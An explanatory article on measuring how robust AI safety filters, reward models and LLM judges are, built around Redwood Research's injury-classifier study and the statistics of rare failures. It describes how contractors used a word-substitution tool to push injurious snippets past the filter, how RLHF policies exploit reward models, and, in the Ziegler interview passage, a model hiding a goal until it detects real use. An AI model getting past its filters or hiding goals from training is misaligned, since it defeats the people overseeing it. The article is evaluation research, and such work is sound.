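# Measuring the Robustness of Learned Evaluators: Attacker Effort, Attack Success and Residual Failure Rates

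## What a learned evaluator is and how its reliability is claimed

A learned evaluator is a model trained to score another system's outputs or classify them as acceptable or not. The other system is usually a large language model, which generates text far faster than people can read it, so developers train a second model to evaluate the text. The evaluator's reliability depends on how often it approves outputs it should reject. This rate is difficult to measure once it is low, so claims of very high reliability rest on less direct evidence than they suggest.

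The most familiar form of learned evaluator is a filter that sits between a language model and its users and blocks bad outputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built one to stop answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages. The first classifier uses very little compute and checks every exchange by reading the numbers that Claude's network computes as it writes. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go on to a larger classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores then determines whether the answer continues. Companies rarely rely on a filter alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists classifiers as one layer, alongside the refusals that OpenAI trains into the model and the detection of misuse after the fact.

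Developers use a reward model earlier, during training. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, built reward models from small Llama models by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, then trained them on pairs of responses with one marked as better. A reward model ranks responses rather than blocking them, so it errs by scoring a worse response above a better one.

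The third form is a language-model judge, an ordinary language model given written instructions to grade. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists its uses as scoring benchmarks, producing preference data for RLHF, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and checking quality in live products. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes how some developers also fine-tune a judge on preference data to predict the verdict a person would give.

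Judges have known biases, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 models, reports that judges with very repeatable verdicts often have a severe bias of this kind, so consistency is weak evidence that a judge is right. An older complaint, that judges reward length for its own sake, looks mostly out of date, since the effect was tiny in all 21 models. Judges' biases can also affect tests of other evaluators, because testers often use a judge as the grader, the person or model that decides afterwards whether a failure really occurred. Cunningham and colleagues graded their attackers' results this way.

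### Scores, thresholds and errors

A filter scores each output and rejects those that score above a threshold. A false negative is a bad output that the filter lets through, and a false positive is a good output that it rejects. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, sometimes by a lot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's filter, designed to put robustness first, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The 2026 version flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a month-long trial.

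That last figure is easy to misread. It measures how much the filter blocks and gives no information about the harmful exchanges that passed. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes another production filter, also distinguishes a block rate from an error rate, and explains that estimating the error rate takes a sample of cases with known right answers. In several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues also set thresholds by block rate, choosing whatever threshold refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. This compares rival classifiers at the same refusal rate on those conversations, but leaves their false negative rates uncontrolled.

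In an invented example, a company runs a recipe assistant with a small filter that should stop any recipe containing nuts when the user has mentioned a nut allergy. Graders label 100,000 exchanges drawn at random from the assistant's unfiltered output and find 1,000 bad recipes. The filter misses 10 of those (1%) and wrongly rejects 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones (2%), so its verdict is right 98.01% of the time. A filter that approved everything would be right 99% of the time. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns more generally that when harmless cases dominate, accuracy can stay high despite substantial missed risk.

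### Why one miss can matter more than the average

Whether ten misses in 100,000 is good enough depends on how much harm a miss would do and how many outputs the filter will screen. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a filter to keep injuries out of generated stories. Their paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, uses "high-stakes reliability" to mean the goal of avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. They note that people might closely check a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, while a deployed system could produce hundreds of millions. At the recipe filter's rate, 500 million exchanges would contain 50,000 misses, and a filter a thousand times better would still allow 50. A developer who expects a billion outputs and wants no more than one expected miss needs a miss rate of at most one in a billion.

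The average also applies only while inputs stay ordinary, and often they do not. Tamber and colleagues describe the language model in RLHF as an adversary of the reward model, because training pushes it towards whatever scores high, including bad responses that the reward model overrates. The language model can therefore learn to routinely exploit an error too rare to show up in a random sample. Human attackers similarly look for inputs that filters misjudge. Anthropic is particularly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past the safeguards on most of the questions in a domain, so that one discovery yields many failures.

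### Adversarial training

The standard remedy is adversarial training. Human or automated testers search for inputs on which the evaluator fails, and developers add those inputs to the training data with the correct labels and retrain. The testers then attack the new version. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), an automated attack generated responses that the reward model scored above ordinary ones although they were probably poor. The researchers added about 1,000 of these to the preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded.

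If an attack stops succeeding after a reward model is trained against it, the model may have become sound, or it may have merely adapted to the quirks of that attack. Results from Tamber and colleagues make the second explanation hard to dismiss. They trained a reward model against a mixture of attacks and then gave each test attack up to 512 steps of editing. The success rate of an attack from the mixture, which uses the model's gradients to swap word fragments, fell from 95.3% to 64.7%. The success rate of an attack from outside the mixture, which swaps in words that fit the context, fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%. The training still had some effect on this second attack, since its average number of steps rose from 49 to 83.

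OpenAI sensibly retests its new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which confirms that known jailbreaks stay fixed but doesn't measure how many unknown ones remain. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, adds that as failures become extremely rare, a red team may lack the resources to find even one, while some users may search with more resources than the red team had.

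### The three measures

Most claims of high reliability are based on three quantities. The residual failure rate is the probability of failure on an ordinary input after all training and patching. Ordinary inputs are drawn at random from a stated distribution meant to match normal use, without anyone searching for failures. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals or attempts that a grader judges successful, under a stated budget (the number of attempts, compute or hours allowed) and a stated way of counting. Attacker effort is the time, money or number of queries that a stated kind of attacker spends per failure found.

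In symbols, let $x$ be one item for the evaluator to judge, say a prompt together with the response to it. Write $s(x)$ for the evaluator's score, $\tau$ for the threshold, and $b(x)=1$ if the response really is bad. The failure set $F$ holds every bad item that gets through:

$$F=\{x : b(x)=1 \text{ and } s(x)\le\tau\}$$

For a distribution $D$ of ordinary inputs, the residual failure rate is

$$p=P_{x\sim D}(x\in F)$$

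The Alignment Research Center uses nearly the same notation, $P_{x\sim D}(C(M(x)))$, for the chance that a model $M$ produces an output that a catastrophe detector $C$ flags. Here $p$ measures misses as a share of all items, while the false negative rate measures them as a share of bad items only. For the recipe filter, $p$ is 10 in 100,000 and the false negative rate is 10 in 1,000, so a claim that doesn't specify the denominator can make the failure rate look 100 times lower.

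For an attack $A$ with $m$ goals and a budget of $n$ attempts per goal, the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_A(n)=\frac{\text{number of goals on which } A \text{ reaches } F \text{ within } n \text{ attempts}}{m}$$

The attack success rate at budget $n$ is the share of cases in which at least one of $n$ attacks succeeds. It can only rise with $n$, so it means little without the budget. Some developers report the complement, the defender's success rate. In one of the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship language model, the defender succeeds at budget $n$ only if the model avoids unsafe assistance in all $n$ attacks.

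Let $T_A$ be the effort attacker $A$ spends to reach one failure. The measure is its expected value, $E[T_A]$, usually estimated by dividing total effort by the number of failures found. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's 2026 filter and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions. That gives 1,736 hours per failure, but Cunningham and colleagues also report that the successful attack took 30 hours to discover. The first figure is nearly 60 times the second because it includes all the hours of people who found nothing.

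The two attack measures have a close connection. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as a process that produces inputs, in other words as another distribution, here $Q_A$. If each attempt were an independent draw from $Q_A$ at cost $c$, with chance $q=Q_A(F)$ of landing in the failure set, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_A(n)=1-(1-q)^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[T_A]=c/q$$

This is only a first approximation, because real attackers learn as they go and some goals are harder than others. But it does show that $p$ is the probability of the same set $F$ under a different distribution, and that $p$ cannot be calculated from $q$ alone.

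At the recipe company, an automated attack has 200 goals, each of which is to get a particular recipe containing nuts past the filter. It succeeds on 6 goals at the first attempt (3%) and on 84 within 50 attempts (42%). If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the attack would have succeeded on about 78% of goals within 50 attempts, so some goals must be much harder than others, or the attack keeps repeating itself. Paid testers spend 60 hours and find 12 failures. The company retrains the filter on everything that got through, then measures again with the same threshold and a fresh sample of ordinary exchanges.

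| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Residual failure rate, $p$ | 10 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
| Attack success rate, 50 attempts per goal | 84 of 200 (42%) | 76 of 200 (38%) |
| Attacker effort, paid testers | 5 hours per failure | 10 hours per failure |

The company can truthfully advertise that its filter is now twice as hard to break, but an inexpensive program still breaks it on more than a third of the program's goals. The sample also gives no reason to think anything has changed for a customer with an allergy who types an ordinary request, since the difference between 10 misses and 9 could be due to chance. Why does one round of retraining change one measure but not another, and which measure should be used to decide whether the filter is fit for use?

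Suppose the company tests a million ordinary exchanges, sees no failures, and announces a residual failure rate of one in a billion. The chance of seeing no failures would be 99.9% at that rate, and still about 90% if the real rate were a hundred times higher, at one in ten million. The test therefore barely distinguishes the two rates, and the company needs evidence other than the failure count, which would most likely be zero either way, to justify its claim. OpenAI gives a similar caution about a test in which Astra never attacked the systems planted to tempt it, saying that a zero observed rate there does not establish that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere.

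## One injury filter measured in three ways

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, used all three measures on the same set of classifiers, as part of the story filter project by Ziegler and colleagues. The original goal was a system that never described an injury, as far as anyone could tell, even when people tried to make it fail. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, so its scores are a poor guide to today's filters. The case is still useful because the team published its raw counts and worst examples, and later that year gave a less favorable assessment of its own results.

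### The task and the labels

The system received three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth that didn't introduce a physical injury or make an existing one worse. Redwood chose injuries arbitrarily. It wanted a rule that a large team of non-experts could apply but that nobody could write as a computer program. The labellers used the most natural reading of the text and counted anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut as an injury, including illness and death.

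The three-sentence prompts came from a 300-gigabyte archive of fan fiction. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which Redwood had fine-tuned on the same stories, proposed a fourth sentence. The classifier then estimated the probability of an injury in the whole snippet (the prompt plus the new sentence). If the probability was above the threshold, the system discarded the new sentence and drew another, stopping after 100 attempts. Redwood did not change the language model in these experiments, so any improvement had to come from the classifier.

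More than 100 people labelled snippets, although 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. They could answer yes, no or unsure, and the researchers trained the classifier to treat "unsure" as "yes". Injuries are uncommon in random snippets, so for the first training set the researchers used simple rules to find snippets likely to contain one, such as searching for the word "sliced" near a weapon and away from any food. About 10% of the snippets in that set were injurious.

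### Three rounds of attacks

The first classifier, trained only on those stories, was easy to break by hand. Contractors typed prompts and completions into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it still described an injury. In the second round, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' attacks, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. Labellers then checked these paraphrases, which takes much less time than inventing them.

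For the third round, Redwood built a search tool. A contractor started from an ordinary injurious snippet, and the tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. Clicking a word listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. In one example from the paper, a man loses sight of a survivor in the rubble and says he had expected to search through over a hundred bodies. The classifier scored this snippet at 0.67. The attacker swapped the man's binoculars for a rifle and the rubble for overgrowth, added a clause by hand and accepted many more of the tool's suggestions. After 23 minutes the score was 0.002, although the text, which barely made sense by then, still mentioned a hundred rotting bodies.

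| Source of training data | Snippets | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, selected for likely injuries | 166,210 | 10% |
| Attacks that contractors wrote by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases of those attacks | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewrites with the search tool | 4,904 | 62% |

By these percentages, only about 6,400 of the 18,910 attack snippets really contained an injury. The researchers trained on the harmless ones as well.

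For the final comparison, Redwood trained four classifiers. The baseline saw only stories, and each of the other three added a further round of attack data. The researchers replaced a random story snippet with each attack snippet they added, so each classifier trained on 166,210 snippets, and the volume of data could not explain any improvement in the later ones. Attack data made up about 11% of the last classifier's training set.

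### A very strict threshold

Redwood made each threshold as strict as it could without much loss in story quality. Contractors compared filtered completions with unfiltered ones, and a 50% preference rate for the filtered ones would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. Redwood chose the lowest threshold at which it could be 95% confident that the rate stayed above 48%. The four thresholds fell between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the filter rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 1 in 500 chance of containing an injury.

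At these settings the classifiers rejected about 30% of random snippets. In use they rejected 50–60% of the sentences that the language model proposed, because the system has to sample repeatedly on violent prompts. Contractors hardly noticed the filtering, and preferred the filtered version between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time. A story can continue in many ways, so discarding half the candidates barely lowers quality. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their filter's reliability to this and don't expect every important task to allow so many rejections. The system still found no acceptable continuation for a few of the 5,000 prompts. The baseline rejected all 100 attempts on 4 prompts, and the final classifier did so on 13.

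The attackers had worked against a much looser threshold of 0.05 while producing the training data. Redwood chose it to get more examples, at some risk that they would not resemble the failures that pass the strict threshold.

### Misses on ordinary stories

To measure failures on ordinary inputs, the researchers drew 100,033 new snippets without favouring violent ones. Two people labelled each snippet, and a third settled any disagreement. The labellers found injuries in 2,447 snippets, or 2.4%.

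| Classifier | Missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 3.0 |
| With hand-written attacks | 3 | 4.9 |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 3.4 |
| With tool-assisted rewrites added | 2 | 2.2 |

Attack training made no detectable difference here. The baseline classifier already missed so little that there was almost no room for improvement. With so few misses, the 95% intervals for the failure rates all start at zero and overlap. The researchers also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds and again saw no meaningful difference. This is better evidence than the result at the strict threshold because misses are more common at looser ones.

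Two ways of reporting these results seem to conflict. Redwood's announcement and the paper's introduction give failure rates of 0.003% for the first classifier and 0.002% for the last, but the paper's detailed results list 2 misses for each. The percentages estimate how often an injury survives once the filter is working, which a raw count of misses doesn't quite measure.

Take a prompt so violent that the classifier accepts only one completion in ten. In the test set, each prompt comes with a single completion, so this prompt has a one in ten chance of appearing among the accepted snippets. In use, the system keeps drawing until a completion passes, so the prompt nearly always yields an output. To correct for this, the researchers generated 100 completions per prompt, measured the share $\hat a(u)$ that the classifier accepted for prompt $u$, and gave the prompt a weight of $w(u)=1/\hat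 a(u)$. With $b(u,y)=1$ when completion $y$ really contains an injury, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat F=\frac{\sum w(u)\,b(u,y)}{\sum w(u)}$$

where both sums run over the snippets that the classifier accepts. The weights in the bottom sum add up to roughly the number of test prompts, about 100,000. The baseline's two misses must therefore have carried a combined weight of about 3.0, and the final classifier's two misses about 2.2. That difference, plus rounding, accounts for the whole apparent improvement from 0.003% to 0.002%.

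Each classifier missed two snippets, and they had one miss in common. Both let through a line implying that someone had died in a past life, which technically counts as an injury. The baseline also missed a clear case, a passing mention of a character who had died, which the final classifier caught. The final classifier instead missed a remark that a man hadn't looked so good the last time the speaker saw him. The researchers thought he was probably hurt or ill, though he might have been drunk. If the labellers had not counted that remark as an injury, the final classifier would have had one miss instead of two.

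### Time needed to find a failure

The researchers then had contractors attack all four classifiers and divided the total time spent by the number of successful attacks. Each working day, they randomly assigned each contractor to one classifier without revealing which one. Random assignment kept the strongest attackers from gathering on one classifier, and a full day on the same classifier gave contractors a chance to learn its weaknesses. Two other contractors decided whether each attack really contained an injury, and a third broke ties.

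With the search tool, attackers took an average of 13 minutes per successful attack against the baseline and 26 minutes against the final classifier. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. Training on attacks thus roughly doubled attacker effort in both cases, while the failure rate on ordinary stories barely changed.

The tool sped attackers up less than Redwood first thought. In an early informal trial, one contractor produced a success every 20 minutes with it and one in 3.5 hours without it, a tenfold difference. Across the larger group, the tool made people 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. An estimate of attacker effort based on one person can therefore be badly off.

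Redwood also tested each classifier on the attacks that contractors had built against the others. This is the study's closest measure to an attack success rate, but it uses a fixed set of human attacks rather than an automated attacker with a set number of attempts. The final classifier caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier ones. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had not removed.

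These results should exclude each classifier's error rate on attacks aimed at itself. When Redwood collected the data, the tool accepted a snippet only if the target classifier let it through, so this rate is always 100%, however long the classifier took to break.

### Ten thousand dollars or eight

Redwood estimated that finding one failure by random sampling would cost around $10,000, because at the baseline's failure rate of 0.003%, someone would need to label about 30,000 outputs. A contractor searching with the tool needed 13 minutes, which cost about $8. Redwood described this as about a thousand times cheaper.

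A reader objected that the comparison was unfair because contractors without the tool would also find failures far more often than 0.003% of the time. The later timings support this objection. At the same hourly rate, 20 minutes of unassisted work costs about $12, and the tool lowers that only to about $8. Almost all of the saving therefore comes from looking for failures on purpose.

The two prices are also for different kinds of failure. The $10,000 failure is one that the language model produced by itself from an ordinary prompt. The contractor could write or edit both the prompt and the completion, so the $8 failure may be a sentence that the language model would practically never generate. Redwood allowed this deliberately, partly because it sped up the work and partly because a future AI system might try to get around its filter. That risk is a fair reason to want such failures fixed,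 but their price is a poor measure of how often users would see an injury.

### Redwood's second thoughts

Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), reassessed the project that September in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He regretted the positive tone of the original announcement. The team had fallen well short of its target. Failures still turned up in random samples, attack training hadn't reduced their rate, and blatant failures were still possible.

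Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, used the rewriting tools to build one of these in about 40 minutes. It starts with a couple enjoying a garden. Then the man's eyes explode and he dies instantly while spouting military jargon. The classifier gave a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold. The paper's appendix includes a very similar example, with an exploding heart, which took a researcher about an hour.

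Contractors mostly found much milder failures. In a typical one, a character glares at his trouser leg as the fabric darkens from the inside, which implies bleeding without mentioning it. Redwood had asked the contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury vague. A mix-up with the labelling company also removed the "unsure" option from the test labels, so many borderline snippets were labelled as definite injuries. The rise from 13 to 26 minutes therefore applies mainly to borderline cases and may not hold for graphic injuries, such as a character's eyes exploding.

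A follow-up check raised doubts about what the classifier had learned. A classifier should normally score a recognisable injury above 0.5. This one gave more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back from training a score below 0.5, although labellers had found injuries in about two thirds of them. Any protection it had gained therefore came from small shifts in very low scores, which mattered only because the threshold was so strict.

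dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of Redwood's own attacks and becoming wary of text in that style. Many contractors had found a simple trick and reused it, and Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting data with the final tool. If so, little of the gain would carry over to other kinds of attack, as happened with Tamber and colleagues' reward models.

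In the comments, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 also misjudged the exploding-eyes example when he asked whether it contained violence, but got it right when he had it work through the text sentence by sentence. Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because the example came from an attack on Redwood's classifier, and that the relevant test would be how easily the same tools could break GPT-3. That is the right standard for comparing two filters, but Pope's result with step-by-step reasoning is still worth following up.

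### Whether a doubling is much

When Redwood first announced the results, a critic argued that doubling the attacker's effort was not a substantial gain in robustness. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough to make it impossible for an unassisted person to find a failure. He allowed that repeated doublings could eventually make a filter safe, but said the first is probably the easiest. After that first doubling, finding one failure took an attacker 26 minutes. That time would have to double about 12 more times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

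Redwood's researchers agreed that they had a long way to go. They blamed the small model and the shortage of attack data, since 4,900 tool-assisted examples aren't many for a network with 304 million parameters. They expected larger models to learn more from each example, which is plausible, but this experiment can't test it, and attackers of larger models would also have better tools. They still thought the classifier was fairly robust by the standards of the field. They guessed that a person without tools would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure, though they hadn't tried this on the final classifier.

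Other critics found the outcome predictable. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers against changes too small for people to notice, and the best defences on one standard benchmark still failed more than half the time. Redwood's problem was harder because attackers could write anything. dmz did not take the project as proof that the approach fails, because the team's own choices could explain the weak results. He would now reward contractors for blatant failures, retrain after many small batches of attacks, and choose a task on which a model can't fail just by misunderstanding a sentence.

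Ziegler had already called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Filan (2022), *17 - Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Asked how to weigh the two kinds of measurement, he related them to a model that behaves well in training while hiding a different goal. Such a model might wait for a striking sign that it was in real use, and adversarial tests are a rough way to look for such a sign. Or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably never reveal it but wide use eventually would, and only the failure rate on ordinary inputs is relevant to this second case.

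Filan suggested a third possibility, that the model could steer events towards an untested situation and fail there. Ziegler agreed that this was plausible but thought the steering would itself be unacceptable behaviour, and that human oversight should catch it before the final failure. Redwood's filter evaluated one sentence at a time, so neither the 2 misses nor the 26 minutes measures this risk.

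## Measuring the failure rate on ordinary inputs

Random sampling is the most direct way to estimate a residual failure rate. The tester draws a sample from a stated distribution of inputs, has graders judge the outputs, and puts an interval around the resulting failure rate. Multiplying that rate by the number of outputs expected in use gives the expected number of failures. The statistics are fairly simple, but measuring low failure rates requires very large samples and nearly perfect graders. Redwood, for example, based its failure rates on two or three misses in a random sample of 100,033 story snippets.

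### The distribution, the sample and the denominator

A failure rate applies only to a stated distribution, which should be described precisely enough for someone else to draw a second sample. Ziegler and colleagues came close to this by picking random passages from the fan fiction archive, capping their length at 1,200 characters and dropping any that weren't in English. Choices like these matter a lot, since injuries made up 10% of the snippets selected for training, 5% of a validation set and 2.4% of the final test sample. The final sample was still skewed because Redwood had fine-tuned the language model on only the first part of an alphabetical archive, which had too many stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider.

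The tester also has to decide what counts as one item. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to measure how often users see posts that break its rules. The system counts views rather than posts because one post may get many views and another none. For the recipe assistant, sampling exchanges rather than customers gives more weight to people who use it often.

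Graders then judge each output, ideally without knowing where it came from. Redwood withheld the source of each snippet from its labellers. Two labellers judged each test snippet, and they disagreed on 391 snippets (0.39%).

The recipe filter's 10 misses give a false negative rate of 1% and a residual failure rate of 0.0100%. They make up 0.0103% of the 97,030 exchanges that the filter accepted. The last two figures are close because the filter rejects few exchanges. Whether to divide by all exchanges or only accepted ones matters more for Redwood's filter, which rejected around a quarter of harmless snippets. Only the rates per exchange can be multiplied by traffic to predict failures. The false negative rate is more useful for comparing filters across settings, because it doesn't depend directly on how common bad outputs are.

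A tester who needs only the residual failure rate can skip labelling the outputs that the filter rejects, since a rejected output can't be a miss. The false negative rate requires those labels too, because its denominator includes the bad outputs that the filter caught.

### An interval from very few misses

Suppose each of $n$ independent outputs has the same chance $p$ of being a miss. The number of misses $K$ then follows a binomial distribution:

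$$P(K\le k\mid p)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves out any value of $p$ that would make the observed count surprisingly low or high. Its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer misses would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more would have a 2.5% chance:

$$P(K\le k\mid p_U)=0.025,\qquad P(K\ge k\mid p_L)=0.025$$

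When $p$ is tiny and $n$ is large, only the expected count $\lambda=np$ matters, and the binomial distribution is almost exactly a Poisson distribution. For two misses, the equations become

$$e^{-\lambda_U}\left(1+\lambda_U+\tfrac{\lambda_U^2}{2}\right)=0.025,\qquad 1-e^{-\lambda_L}(1+\lambda_L)=0.025$$

The solutions are $\lambda_U\approx 7.2$ and $\lambda_L\approx 0.24$. Two misses in about 100,000 snippets are therefore compatible with any rate from roughly 0.2 to 7 per 100,000, a thirtyfold range. The recipe filter's 10 misses give a proportionally narrower interval, from 4.8 to 18 per 100,000.

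With no misses at all, only an upper bound is possible. The chance of a clean test is $(1-p)^n$, and the usual bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 outputs with no misses gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, and a test of 100,000 with no misses gives 3 per 100,000. The tester must fix the number of trials in advance. Someone who keeps sampling after a miss and stops once the bound looks good enough will too often report a bound below the true failure rate.

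The bootstrap, a popular alternative, redraws samples from the data already collected, but it works badly with so few misses. If a test finds no misses, every redrawn sample also has none, so the interval runs from zero to zero. Redwood used the bootstrap for its failure rates because some snippets carried up to 100 times the weight of others. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the resulting intervals are probably too narrow, since the sample could easily have left out a few rare, heavily weighted misses. By their formula, one extra miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the baseline's estimate more than tenfold.

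### From a rate to a number of failures

The expected number of failures in $N$ outputs is $pN$, and multiplying the ends of the interval for $p$ by $N$ gives the range for that number. At 500 million outputs, the range from 0.24 to 7.2 per 100,000 becomes about 1,200 to 36,000 failures. Any claim about deployment should give both ends, because the best estimate of 10,000 alone looks far more certain than it is.

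The gap between the number of queries tested and the number handled in use is often much wider than Redwood's. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures can't rule out 3 million failures in a day with a billion queries.

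Where even one failure would be a disaster, the more useful number is the chance of at least one:

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

Jones and colleagues use a version of this formula that gives each query its own probability of failure. At a failure rate of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure in a billion outputs would be 63%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the rate would have to be about one in 20 billion.

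### What more precision costs

Ziegler and colleagues call random sampling very expensive for reliable classifiers, and note that their best and worst classifiers differed by a single miss. How large a sample would show whether a rate of 2 per 100,000 is really better than 3? For two independent samples of equal size, a standard approximation for the number of inputs per classifier is

$$n\approx\frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 5\times10^{-5}}{(10^{-5})^2}\approx 3.9\text{ million}$$

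The two $z$ values are points on the normal curve that correspond to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. Redwood's estimate of $10,000 to label 30,000 outputs is about 33 cents a label. At that rate, the labels for each classifier would cost about $1.3 million, or twice that if two people judge every output.

Testing both classifiers on the same inputs, as Redwood did, takes less grading. Graders need to judge only the outputs on which the classifiers disagree, because an output that both accept or both reject can't affect the difference between them. This approach may also need fewer inputs. In the best case, where the worse classifier misses everything the better one misses and more, about 800,000 would be enough.

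Proving that a rate is very low costs about as much as comparing two low rates. By the rule of three, a bound of one in a million takes 3 million trials without a miss, or about $1 million at 33 cents a label. A filter that only just meets the bound would almost certainly miss at least once and fail this test. Even at half that rate, one in two million, it would fail 78% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, its rate would have to be about one in 13 million. Allowing one miss makes a filter below the bound more likely to pass, but the same bound then takes 4.7 million trials.

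### Labelling suspicious outputs first

Most of those labels would go to outputs that are obviously fine. Stratified sampling saves money by dividing the outputs into groups, called strata, and labelling more heavily where failures are likely. The tester then weights each group by its true share of the traffic. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of all outputs, and graders find $k_h$ misses among $n_h$ labelled outputs, the estimate and its approximate variance are

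$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\frac{k_h}{n_h},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p)\approx\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

Suppose the recipe company runs its traffic through a second, slower model that flags 1% of exchanges as suspicious. That 1% contains 9 of every 10 misses. The company labels 25,000 suspicious exchanges and 75,000 others. Graders find 225 misses among the suspicious exchanges and 1 among the others.

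| Group | Share of traffic | Labelled | Misses | Contribution per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1% | 25,000 | 225 | 9.0 |
| Everything else | 99% | 75,000 | 1 | 1.3 |

The estimate is 10.3 per 100,000, about as precise as one from labelling 600,000 exchanges at random. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second group, where one miss more or less changes the estimate by 1.3 per 100,000. The company should therefore use most of its labels there, even though it will find almost no misses. The best split, called Neyman allocation, makes each group's sample size proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, which here would put 23% of the labels in the suspicious group. It requires a guess at each group's failure rate $p_h$, which a small pilot sample can supply.

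If the company labels only the suspicious exchanges, its estimate settles at 9 per 100,000 instead of 10, however many labels it buys. This error becomes larger relative to the real rate once the company retrains the filter on the misses it found. If retraining removes 8 of the 9 suspicious misses and leaves the hidden one, the company will report 1 per 100,000 when the real rate is 2.

Dobi and colleagues avoid this at Pinterest by giving every post some chance of selection. A post with $C$ views and a risk score $s$ from the company's safety models gets a selection weight of

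$$w=C\,(s+\epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Posts without a score get the day's median, so new content stays in the sample. Each selected post then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which removes the bias towards risky posts. If the risk model gets worse, the interval usually widens but the estimate doesn't become biased.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, use stratified sampling with trained classifiers to estimate the share of violations that a platform catches. A filter's own scores can define the groups in a similar way, but its worst misses may be outputs that it scores very low, which fall in the group with the fewest labels. It is safer to define the groups with a second model that was trained differently.

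With reweighting, a single miss with a large weight can dominate the result. Dobi and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, $(\sum a_i)^2/\sum a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the weight of item $i$. It is a useful warning but a poor measure of overall precision. In the recipe example, it falls from 100,000 to about 76,000 even though the estimate becomes six times as efficient. Dobi and colleagues sensibly also track the number of violations in the sample, which they regard as the limiting factor when violations are rare.

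Researchers have developed more elaborate versions for language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes early methods that grouped test cases by a model's confidence and sampled evenly within each group. In newer methods, a surrogate model that needs little compute picks the cases to label, and a correction removes the bias from picking them unevenly. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) points out that the recent method AcTracer does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. That is a good reason to prefer a simpler design with known selection probabilities when the estimate will support a claim about safety.

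### When the grader makes mistakes

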